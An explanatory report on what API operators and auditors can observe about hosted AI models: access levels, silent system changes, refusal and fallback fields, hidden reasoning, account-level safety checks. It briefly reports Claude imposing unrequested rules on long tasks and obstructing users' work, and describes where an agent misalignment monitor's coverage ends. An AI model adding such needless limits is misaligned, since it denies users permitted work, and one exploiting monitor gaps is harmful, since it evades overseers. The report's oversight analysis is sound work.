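# What operators and auditors can and cannot learn about AI models they reach only through an API and a system card

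## Who sees what when another company hosts the model

Many organisations build products on AI language models that other companies run. Their software sends text to the hosting company's computers through an API (application programming interface), which returns the model's reply with a few status fields. Customers also have the system card, a document in which the hosting company reports its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. When a reply goes wrong, customers and anyone checking on their behalf often have only the request, the reply, the status fields and the system card to work with.

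An invented airline, for example, has a customer-service tool of this kind. For months it has told passengers which flights they can move to, what the change costs and how to claim a refund. Then, over a week or so, its answers get vaguer. Passengers who ask about refunds are told that policies vary and that they should check the website. The airline's engineers find the same instructions, fare rules and model name in every request, and no request has returned an error. Nobody at the airline can tell why the answers seem vaguer. The hosting company may have changed the model, tightened a filter, moved some traffic to a cheaper model or introduced a bug. Passengers may have started asking harder questions, or nothing may have changed and the staff are noticing ordinary variation.

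Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that degraded its Claude models' replies at the same time in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a customer whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers therefore had persistent trouble while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

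Anthropic took most of August to open an investigation because the early complaints looked like normal feedback. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison called one of these faults notable because complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded. An operator's report of a real fault can therefore look much like an unfounded complaint at first.

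### The parties

The provider is the company that hosts the model and runs the systems around it. It has the model, the filters, the routing rules and whatever logs it keeps, so in principle it can observe nearly everything that happens between a request and a reply. Its staff may see less. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy controls limited how and when engineers could read customers' conversations. This protected customers but also kept engineers from seeing the faulty replies they needed to reproduce the bugs.

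The operator is the organisation that builds a product or workflow on the provider's model, here the airline. In its published guidance on Claude's behaviour, Anthropic describes operators as companies and individuals that access Claude through the API, and says they take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms when they accept its usage policies. An operator knows what instructions and documents it gives the model and can log every request and reply, but it cannot see what the provider's system does in between. Operators often do not follow conversations live, and some run automated pipelines with no human user, so quality can decline for a while before anyone notices.

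The end user, in this case a passenger, usually sees only the conversation and not the operator's instructions. A passenger who gets a vague answer therefore cannot tell whether the airline told the model to be vague or the provider caused it.

An external auditor is a person or body outside the provider that checks claims about the model or the systems around it. The auditor might be a consultancy, a university group, a government institute or a regulator. What an auditor can observe depends almost entirely on the access the provider grants or the law requires.

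### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, in terms that much later work has borrowed. Black-box access means that a person can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gave to the words it might have produced. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set), its internal computations, and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development and deployment, such as source code, training data, internal test results and details of how the provider serves the model.

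The last kind of access can accompany any of the others, and its depth varies widely. Casper and colleagues count even a short public model card as a limited form of it, though it provides far less than full records of training and testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines the two scales into three levels, pairing black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

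The literature uses "grey-box" in two ways. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a company that deploys someone else's model as the standard example of a grey-box investigator, because the company holds its own logs, prompts and document stores. From here on, this report uses the definition from Casper and colleagues, under which those records do not change the company's access to the model. The airline may therefore have perfect records of its own half of the exchange but only black-box access to the provider's half.

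### The model, the system and their documents

Strictly speaking, a model is the trained network, which takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. An operator using an API reaches a system that contains the model. The system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), safeguard classifiers (separate automated checks that read requests or replies and can stop or redirect them), the routing that decides which model or server handles a request, and any tools the model can call, such as a search engine.

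The difference matters a good deal when replies get worse. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut delays.
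- On March 26 it shipped a bug that, in any session left idle for over an hour, threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance from this.

None of the three faults changed a model's weights. Anthropic reported that they did not affect its API, so a developer who called the same models directly would not have encountered them.

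In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) group such changes by layer. The model layer covers retraining or compressing the weights. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, routing and the computing budget for each request. A surface layer covers differences such as those between a provider's chatbot and its API. Abraham and Bucknall argue that governance frameworks focus mostly on the model layer, although many changes happen at the system layer. One of their examples is Microsoft's Azure service, which by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Two operators who name the same model can therefore be using different systems.

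A truthful answer from the provider may therefore not give the airline the information it needs. According to Willison, Anthropic has stressed in the past that it does not change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. That assurance is useful, but it would have remained true throughout the Claude Code episode without explaining why users were getting worse results.

The documents that providers publish follow the same division, at least in theory. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a model card as covering one model's intended uses, its measured performance and the data behind it. A system card covers a whole system, often several models working together, and can show step by step how the system turns an actual input into a result. A model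 card for the airline's model could be accurate without mentioning the filter that made the answers vague, but a system card should include it.

Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article, points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a routed product, with a fast model, a reasoning model, a router between them and smaller fallback models, whereas Anthropic uses the same label for documents on a model release, covering capabilities, safety tests and the decision to deploy. NTIA found that both kinds of card vary widely in breadth and depth, and noted that this makes it hard for readers to distinguish what a company chose to leave out from what it does not know.

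### Three questions about one reply

The airline's engineers would probably say they want to know what happened. That request contains three questions, each of which needs a different kind of information.

To learn what the provider's system did to a particular request, an operator needs information about that request: which model produced the reply, whether a classifier intervened, and whether the system added or removed any text. General disclosures, however candid, give odds at best. For example, Anthropic's postmortem says that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the worst hour of August 31, 2025. An operator who received a poor reply from Sonnet 4 in that hour cannot tell from this percentage whether its own request was one of them.

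*Why did the system do that?* If a classifier stepped in, the answer is the rule it applied and the provider's reason for having that rule. If the model itself produced the vague reply, there may be no rule to look up, and an explanation would have to come from its training and internal computations. US government guidance also separates this question from the previous one. In the accountability report, NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) uses "transparency" for communicating what a system did and "explainability" for how it made its decisions. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a conceptual paper on hidden steering of replies, argues that an outsider generally cannot attribute a reply to one cause from outputs alone, though word probabilities, policy documents or auditable code can narrow the possibilities considerably.

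Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical incident to show how the search for a cause depends on what the investigator can access. A financial advisory firm's hosted assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, malicious instructions hidden in an input, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and documents, and rerun the parts it controls, while the provider can examine the training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to probe the system from outside, perhaps building a substitute model to study, and can be much less confident in its conclusions. The firm and the provider would most likely have to pool their evidence to check all five causes.

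A perfect record of one request does little to show whether the same thing would happen again. For that, the operator needs to know which version of the system it was using, whether that version is still running, how often the same input gives the same result, and whether the provider will announce the next change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long such knowledge lasts. The study asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups, and how much, while the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months, using 248,400 API calls. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the study's access path. The fourth was still available under the same identifier but showed a significantly different pattern of bias.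 Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size.

The result covers only one model, so it does not show how common such shifts are, but it does show that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Facchini points out that the organisation that deploys the model has to answer for its decisions, even though the provider controls when the model changes. The operator also cannot safely treat the system card as a fixed point of comparison. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the system being served is the one described in the safety documents.

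One of these questions can be answered without the others. Anthropic suspected that one of the 2025 bugs, a compiler fault that could discard the most probable next word, had also affected Sonnet 4. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on that model but reversed the change there anyway. This made a recurrence less likely but did not establish whether any Sonnet 4 customer had received a reply damaged by the fault.

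### The gap in the other direction

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* finds that both operators and developers can lack information about an AI system. It treats the flow of information as the first link in a chain that leads to independent evaluation and then to consequences such as liability and regulation. Operators may not know enough to use a system properly in their own setting. For example, an employer using a hiring tool may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Developers may know little about where their systems are deployed and, as NTIA puts it, may therefore make inaccurate claims about their products or fail to communicate limitations.

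In one example from Anthropic's guidance, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. A new employee would guess that the airline does not want to appear to give authoritative advice about delays, although out of context the instruction looks odd and might seem to withhold something useful. Anthropic wants Claude to give operators the same benefit of the doubt, because they will not always explain their instructions. The provider's engineers may not know the reasons either, so if they read a log full of evasive replies about the weather, they cannot tell whether the tool is faulty or doing what the airline wanted.

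General testing by the provider does not make up for this. In 2025 Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In 2026 the company tested the new length limits for several weeks and saw no decline. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests after customers complained. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

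## What happens to a single request, and what the caller is told

The airline's engineers already have some evidence in the status fields of each reply, but software often discards these fields after extracting the text. They can answer some questions about a single request, depending on where in the provider's system the problem occurred.

Between arrival and reply, a request can go through seven steps:

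1. An input classifier reads the request and may stop it.
2. The system may add instructions or alter the ones the operator sent.
3. Routing decides which model runs.
4. The model writes a reply, or declines to.
5. An output classifier reads what the model has written and may stop it.
6. If a classifier has stopped the request, a different model may answer instead (the fallback).
7. If the model reasoned before answering, another model may summarise that reasoning for the caller.

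This order is simplified. An output classifier can interrupt a model that is still generating its response, and once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests may bypass the requested model.

### Before the model writes

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its newer models, including Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including the latest message, stored memory, search results, files and material from connected services. The airline's tool attaches fare rules and booking notes to each question, so a passage in one of those documents could trigger a block on a harmless refund question. The caller would learn that a classifier had stopped the request, but not which passage caused it.

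Added or altered instructions leave less trace than any other step. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists "prompt transformation" among the default safety settings for OpenAI's models on Azure. A caller who sees only the reply generally cannot tell what text the model received. For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic planned for this kind of unmarked change. Its system card, as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), named prompt modification as one way to limit certain answers without notice.

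Anthropic uses the term "thinking" for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An operator's software might switch thinking on or off partway through a turn, for instance between a tool call and its result. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the API then silently disables thinking for that request instead of returning an error, and may also strip earlier reasoning from the conversation. Anthropic advises checking whether the reply contains any thinking blocks. However, many current models skip thinking on simple questions even when it is enabled, so a missing block does not prove that the API disabled it.

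Callers can more easily see which model produced a reply, because each reply has a `model` field with the model's name. But the name does not identify the server or the settings, so it would not have exposed the 2025 routing bug.

### Why the reply ended

Every successful reply from Anthropic's API has a `stop_reason`. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, the most common being `end_turn`, which means that the model finished naturally. Many replies that look cut off have one of two other values. `max_tokens` means that the reply reached the operator's length limit, counted in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and `model_context_window_exceeded` means that the conversation reached the maximum length the model can handle. Hidden reasoning counts towards the operator's limit, so a reply can stop after two visible sentences because the model used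 most of the limit on reasoning.

An empty reply does not necessarily mean a block. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens and no text, with the stop reason `end_turn`, typically because the operator's software has added text immediately after a tool's result and the model treats its turn as finished.

A model can also decline in ordinary prose, or give a vague answer, and then finish naturally. The status fields then look the same as they do for a full answer. If the airline's vague replies about refunds all have `end_turn`, the engineers can rule out a reported block and a length limit, but not the other possible causes.

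Anthropic's documentation also blurs the distinction between a classifier's refusal and the model's own. Its current pages describe `refusal` as a value that safety classifiers return. However, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, states that a classifier's block and a refusal by the model both appear as `refusal`, and that the category shows which classifier was responsible. A named category is therefore good evidence that a classifier caused the refusal, but without one it is harder to tell whether the refusal came from a classifier or the model.

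Users of Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 met a less visible form of the problem when Claude seemed to obstruct long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic explained the behaviour in November. He said that Claude can set itself extra rules during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful. He called this an excess of caution and denied that Anthropic had trained the model to sabotage work. No classifier is involved, so there is no block to report, and users saw only that the work was going badly.

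### How Anthropic reports a refusal

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the API returns HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that monitoring based on error rates will not detect these refusals. Refused requests in a batch likewise come back with the result type "succeeded". A dashboard at the airline could show no errors all week while classifiers refused hundreds of requests.

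The refusal itself is in the `stop_reason` field, and a second field, `stop_details`, holds a category and an explanation. As of November 2026 there are five named categories:

- `cyber` covers possible cyber harm, such as malware.
- `bio` covers possible biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- `frontier_llm` covers help with developing competing AI models.
- `reasoning_extraction` covers requests for the model's internal reasoning in the text of the reply.
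- `general_harms` covers other areas of the usage policy.

A refusal's category identifies a policy area but does not establish that the request was harmful. Anthropic notes that benign work can trigger `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `general_harms`. When a refusal does not map to a named area, the category and explanation are both null (empty) and will not be filled in later.

The explanation is a sentence written for people to read, such as one saying that the request could enable cyber harm. Its wording can change, and Anthropic tells developers to display it, not parse it with software. An auditor who counted refusals by searching for a particular phrase could see the count drop suddenly just because Anthropic had reworded the sentence.

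A refusal can come before the model has produced any text or partway through its reply. If the operator streams replies, receiving them piece by piece as the model writes, some of the answer may already be on the passenger's screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat this text as incomplete and discard it.

Whether Anthropic charges for a refused request depends on when the refusal comes and on its category. If it comes partway through a response, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already streamed. If it comes before any text, Anthropic charges only when the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic says these charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it chose those categories because it measured few false alarms in them as of September 2026. Operators cannot see those measurements. They also cannot tell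 from the token counts whether they were charged, because the counts appear in the reply either way.

These rules are recent. The June guide by Bricken and colleagues listed only three categories and no input charge for requests blocked before any output. A team comparing its June and November logs would find new categories and new charges even if its traffic had stayed the same.

### When another model answers

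In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default and the user sees a notice. API customers have to turn it on in each request; otherwise they receive the refusal. The setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so one part of the airline's product may fall back while another returns refusals.

An operator can name up to three fallback models or leave the choice to Anthropic by setting `fallbacks` to "default". Default routing picks a model according to the category of the refusal, and Anthropic changes the routing as its recommendations change. It does not publish each model's routing in the Models API, where developers look up a model's properties. Its help pages give some of the routing. For Fable 5 and 5.1, biology requests go to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking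 behavior* (2026) reports the same routing for Fable 5.2. In June, both categories had gone to Opus 4.8. An operator on default routing can find out which model answered only afterward, so one that needs to know beforehand has to name the models itself.

Three things in the reply mark an ordinary fallback. The `model` field names the model that answered. A `fallback` block in the content gives the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list has one entry for each attempt, with its token counts. A fallback happens only when a safety classifier declines a request, so an overloaded server or a rate limit can't have caused the switch.

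Some cases are harder to read.

**Later turns.** After a conversation falls back, Anthropic records which model served it and keeps that record for about an hour. Later requests in the conversation go straight to that model if they have fallback enabled. If a passenger's first message trips a classifier and the second asks about baggage, the fallback model may answer both. The second reply then has no `fallback` block, because no model declined that turn. The engineers can recognise it from the `model` field and from `usage.iterations`, which contains a `fallback_message` entry and no entry for the requested model. To find the category, they have to go back to the turn that tripped the classifier. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so the requested model may start answering again at any point.

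When a fallback model takes over partway through a streamed reply, it continues from the text already written, and the `fallback` block marks the switch. The stream's opening event names the requested model, so a log that stores only that event wrongly attributes the whole reply to that model. In a non-streamed reply, the API drops the first model's partial text, and the fallback model starts over without seeing it. The result differs from a block before any output only in `usage.iterations`, where the declined attempt shows output tokens for text the operator never received.

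If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the first model's refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that names a model to try directly. Without that field, an engineer might conclude that both models had refused, even though the fallback model never ran.

The fallback model sometimes runs under different conditions from the requested model. In the current version of the feature, Sonnet 5 runs with thinking off when it takes over a Sonnet 5.5 request made at the lowest thinking setting. Many fallback models also cannot read the earlier model's saved reasoning, so the API removes it. In a long conversation, this might make the answer worse for reasons unrelated to the fallback model's general ability.

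Professional testers had trouble with these signals when Fable 5 came out. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code recorded model switches in a separate log event, not in the answer's text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, about 35% of tasks triggered a refusal. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap does not measure how the switch affected the pass rate.

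The testing firm Vals AI made a cleaner comparison by scoring the same run in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. An operator who reads only the first figure could easily overestimate how often Fable 5 itself will answer scientific questions.

### Reasoning the caller cannot read

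An operator trying to find out why a model gave a vague answer can't read its reasoning in the original form, because no setting in Anthropic's API returns it. The most a caller can get is a summary written by a different model. Newer Claude models return an empty thinking block by default, so an operator has to request even the summary.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that also sells access to Claude. AWS's *Extended thinking* adds that the instructions given to the summarising model may change. Two summaries from different months could therefore differ even if the underlying reasoning was the same.

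The caller receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, in a field called `signature`, and sends it back with later messages so that the model can continue from it. The airline's logs may therefore contain the complete reasoning behind every vague answer, but only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic bills for all the reasoning tokens, whether or not it returns any text for them. When the block is empty, the gap between the billed output and the visible answer roughly shows how much the model reasoned, but not what the reasoning contained.

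Anthropic says that its summaries of a model's reasoning keep the key ideas while preventing misuse. Callers can't check whether the key ideas are kept, because they don't see the original reasoning. A summary can suggest a hypothesis, such as that the model thought a fare rule was out of date, but it is weak evidence that the model considered nothing else.

### What Azure and Gemini return

Azure gives callers more detail about its content filters, including for requests that pass. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes separate results for the prompt and the reply. For each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), the caller gets a severity of safe, low, medium or high, and a true-or-false value for whether the filter blocked the text. Azure can return these annotations even for filters that the operator has set not to block. An operator could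 therefore notice its traffic shifting from "safe" to "low" before any request failed. Anthropic's API has no equivalent, because `stop_details` is empty unless the request ends in a refusal.

Azure's optional detectors add fields for things such as attempts to override the model's instructions and text that matches protected material. The filter for personal information has a flag for redaction, though providers rarely mark alterations. The groundedness check, which tests whether a reply keeps to its source material, can give the start and end positions of the passage it flagged. The annotations for the four harm categories don't include positions.

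When Azure blocks something, the caller gets either an error from Microsoft or a reply whose finish reason is `content_filter`. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a developer posting as dw-eastwind (2026) described one such error in June 2026. A system for quoting prices on industrial safety equipment had sent a query about a detection tube for low concentrations of gas. Azure returned HTTP status 400, which signals a problem with the request. It had rated one category relating to physical harm "medium" and filtered it, while every other category was safe or undetected.

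The developer concluded that a chemical term in the product's name had probably triggered the filter. That is a sensible guess, and the fields narrow the search to one category, but they do not show which words affected the result or whether "medium" was borderline.

Google's signals depend on which of its interfaces the operator uses. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google Cloud returns a `blockReason` for a blocked prompt and a `finishReason` with a reply. The value `SAFETY` means a configurable filter stopped the reply, `RECITATION` indicates possible copying from a source, and `SPII` indicates sensitive personal information. Another value, `OTHER`, gives about as little information as Anthropic's null.

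The safety ratings beside these fields are unusually precise. In Google's sample of a blocked reply, dangerous content has a probability score of about 0.95 ("high") and a severity score of about 0.43 ("medium"), and a flag shows that this category caused the block. Hate speech has a probability score of about 0.11. A caller who knows the threshold it set can see that the block was not borderline. But the scores apply to the reply as a whole, and the filter removes the reply's text, so the operator cannot read what was scored.

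Most operators will not see these numbers unless they change the default settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the configurable filters are off by default, and Google returns no ratings while they are off. One setting returns scores without blocking, but Google restricts who can use it.

Google's *Safety settings* describes a much sparser signal on the separate Gemini API for developers, where a block arrives as an HTTP 400 error with a code. The codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` mean that the filter stopped the input, while `safety` may refer to either the input or the reply. The API's older method returned block reasons and safety ratings. The newer errors at least show up in ordinary error monitoring, unlike Anthropic's refusals.

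The companies also differ in how long a filter stays the same. Google says it does not update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, so operators on Google Cloud who stay on one model version also keep the same configurable filter. This commitment does not cover the built-in protections, which, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, operators cannot change or switch off.

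Anthropic changes a model's classifiers without changing the model's name. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it in the weeks before August 7. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic released the new version on its own platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. For a while, two operators could have sent the same biology question to Fable 5 and received answers from different models.

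The table sets out the signals at each step. Where it names no company, the signal is Anthropic's.

| Step | Signal that may reach the caller | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | `refusal` with a category or null; severity on Azure; block reason on Google Cloud | The passage responsible; with Anthropic, also the score and the classifier's version |
| Added or altered instructions | Usually none; Azure flags redacted personal information | What text the model finally received |
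| Choice of model | `model` field | The server and its settings; the reason for a default route |
| Generation | `end_turn`, `max_tokens` and other stop reasons | Why a complete reply is vague or declines in prose |
| Output classifier | `refusal` partway through; `content_filter` on Azure; `SAFETY` with ratings on Google Cloud | The withheld text, if the reply arrived whole |
| Fallback | `fallback` block and `usage.iterations` | What the requested model would have written; on later turns, the original category |
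| Summarising | A summary or an empty block, and the billed tokens | The original reasoning and anything the summary left out |

### Reading one logged reply

Suppose the airline's tool requests Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A passenger pastes in a suspicious email about a cancelled flight, including its links, and asks whether it is genuine. The passenger is invented, but the values below come from a sample reply in Anthropic's documentation. The reply arrived all at once rather than as a stream.

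| Field | Logged value | What the engineers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `claude-opus-4-8` | Opus 4.8 wrote the answer the passenger read |
| `fallback` block, from and to | `claude-fable-5` to `claude-opus-4-8` | Fable 5 was tried on this turn, so this is not a leftover route from an earlier one |
| `trigger` | `refusal`, category `cyber` | A safety classifier declined the request in the cyber category; a rate limit or server fault did not cause the switch |
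| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | Opus 4.8 finished naturally, and neither a length limit nor a second block cut it short |
| `stop_details` | null | Nothing more, because this field is filled only when the whole reply ends as a refusal |
| First entry in `usage.iterations` | Fable 5: 535 tokens in, 0 out | The block came before any text, so the API dropped no partial answer |
| Second entry in `usage.iterations` | Opus 4.8: 412 tokens in, 264 out | The fallback attempt ran and produced the answer |

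In a reply that arrives whole, only the zero in the first `usage.iterations` entry shows that the classifier stopped Fable 5 before any output, because the `fallback` block comes first even when the classifier interrupts midway. The zero also affects the bill, since Anthropic does not charge for a `cyber` refusal before any output. The airline therefore pays only for Opus 4.8's attempt, although the log shows 535 tokens for Fable 5. If the category had been `bio`, the airline would have paid for those tokens too.

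The two input counts differ even though both models received the same request. The most likely reason is that the models divide text into tokens differently, but the log is not enough to confirm this.

Because the airline enabled fallback, the passenger gets an answer. But the log keeps only the category, without the written explanation that `stop_details` would otherwise have included.

Several things that the engineers would want to know are missing from the entry:

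- **The passage that triggered the check.** It could be a link in the email, the passenger's question or something in the booking notes. The airline can look through its own copy of the request for candidates, but the reply does not point to any of them.
- **How close the decision was.** The log has no score and no threshold. An obvious match and a marginal one produce the same entry.
- **Which version of the classifier ran.** The entry identifies two models and no classifier. If the same email passes next month, the engineers cannot tell from the logs whether Anthropic retrained the classifier or the result simply varied.
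- **Whether anything besides the text counted.** For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" in its work on reducing false alarms. No field in the entry would show such an influence.
- **Whether the check was right.** A passenger asking about a scam is almost certainly harmless, but that judgement comes from the airline's knowledge of its customers. The category alone would look the same for someone writing malware.
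- **Whether the passenger got a worse answer.** Fable 5 wrote nothing, so there is no original to compare with. The value `end_turn` does not even show that Opus 4.8 helped, since it could have declined politely in its 264 tokens.

The engineers are also trusting the fields to be accurate. They cannot verify from the entry alone that Opus 4.8 wrote the text, or that the `trigger` field records everything that happened to the request before the reply came back.

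## Checks that depend on an account's history

The suspicious email in the airline's log contained the text that triggered the classifier, even if the engineers could not find it. Providers block some other requests because of what the same account sent over previous days, so the cause is not in the blocked request itself. If a product has many users, most of that earlier traffic may have come from people other than the user whose request was blocked.

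According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI found that it could best assess serious cyber risk by looking at whole campaigns instead of single actions. Asking a model to find weaknesses in code is ordinary security work, but hundreds of such requests aimed at a stranger's systems may not be. OpenAI therefore uses strikes to track each account's total risk over time, and experts review cases that escalate.

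Some of the flags behind this tracking are wrong. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether it is risky. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. Only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model replies it flagged were risky. The figures for ordinary traffic would be different, and OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous use. An operator cannot point out the mistaken flags, because the errors it receives do not list the flags behind them.

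### From a warning to the loss of access

OpenAI added checks of this kind to its API with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes three steps:

1. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

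The guide gives no figure for "repeatedly", and OpenAI warns that its criteria may change with new models or new patterns of use.

Suppose the airline ran its tool on GPT-5, and one passenger spent several evenings trying to get dangerous laboratory instructions out of it. If OpenAI then cut off the airline's access, the next passenger to ask about a refund would get an error. The airline's engineers would find nothing in the refund question to explain the error, because the earlier passenger's requests had caused it.

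OpenAI can also take smaller steps, such as holding back a streamed reply while it runs more checks. It then either releases the text or stops the request before any text appears. An operator could easily mistake the pause for a slow server. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

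When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it can block only that user. Every later GPT-5 request from that user fails with an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, which is a problem for anyone blocked by mistake.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out separate rules for API models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber capability. As of November 2026, it names GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. The advice on appeals mentions a seven-day period, which is apparently the length of the suspension, whereas in the GPT-5 process the seven days come before access is cut off.

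### What a user identifier changes

OpenAI can single out one end user only if the operator tells it which requests come from the same user. Operators do this with the `safety_identifier` field, a stable code for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises hashing the username or email address so that the code does not show the original. For visitors who have not logged in, operators can send a session ID instead.

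The identifier is optional, but under the cybersecurity rules OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if requests carry no identifiers. If they do, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Operators have to send the identifier separately to each API and each live voice session, so a product that includes it with text requests but omits it elsewhere is only partly protected.

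An identifier also lets the engineers find the blocked passenger's earlier conversations in their own logs and look for anything that might have raised the risk level. OpenAI says identifiers let it give operators "more actionable feedback" about violations. But they also let OpenAI link one person's requests over time, even if it never learns the person's name.

None of this helps if the traffic did not come through the operator's product. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company says it lost its API account despite using it only for three small website demos. It suspected that someone had stolen and misused one of its API keys (the secret codes that identify a customer's software). The post is unverified and gives only one side of the dispute, but if the company is right, its logs would probably not contain the offending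 requests, because whoever had the key could have sent them straight to OpenAI.

### Appealing without knowing the trigger

The company in that post says it appealed and lost. OpenAI tells customers to appeal through the link in the warning or closure email, explain their account's activity and say why they think the decision was wrong. It does not promise to restore an account after a review. Operators who need access back before a seven-day cyber suspension ends can contact support.

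OpenAI has a separate procedure for harmless requests that it blocks repeatedly. It asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. These details are enough to find a particular request, but they are less useful if earlier traffic from the account caused the block. In June 2026 OpenAI also warned that feedback on a reply "does not immediately remove account-level checks". The current version of the page no longer includes that warning.

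An operator may therefore have to justify weeks of traffic without knowing which requests caused the trouble. Good logs help, as does knowing which customers do legitimate security or biology work.

### What a safety alert contains

OpenAI's Astra models can work as agents, using tools to carry out long tasks, and may misread their instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of this, particularly when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. This check depends on the history of a conversation, not of the whole account.

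The review runs separately from the agent's work and can finish after the agent has acted, so the request that fails may be a harmless next step. The failed request returns HTTP status 403 and the code `misalignment_policy_violation`, and API customers have no general way to resume the conversation.

Coverage depends on how the operator calls the model. OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the operator uses its Responses API with one of three methods for carrying context forward. Other requests to that API can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop. The system does not cover the older Chat Completions API, so a lack of alerts is no reassurance to operators that use it.

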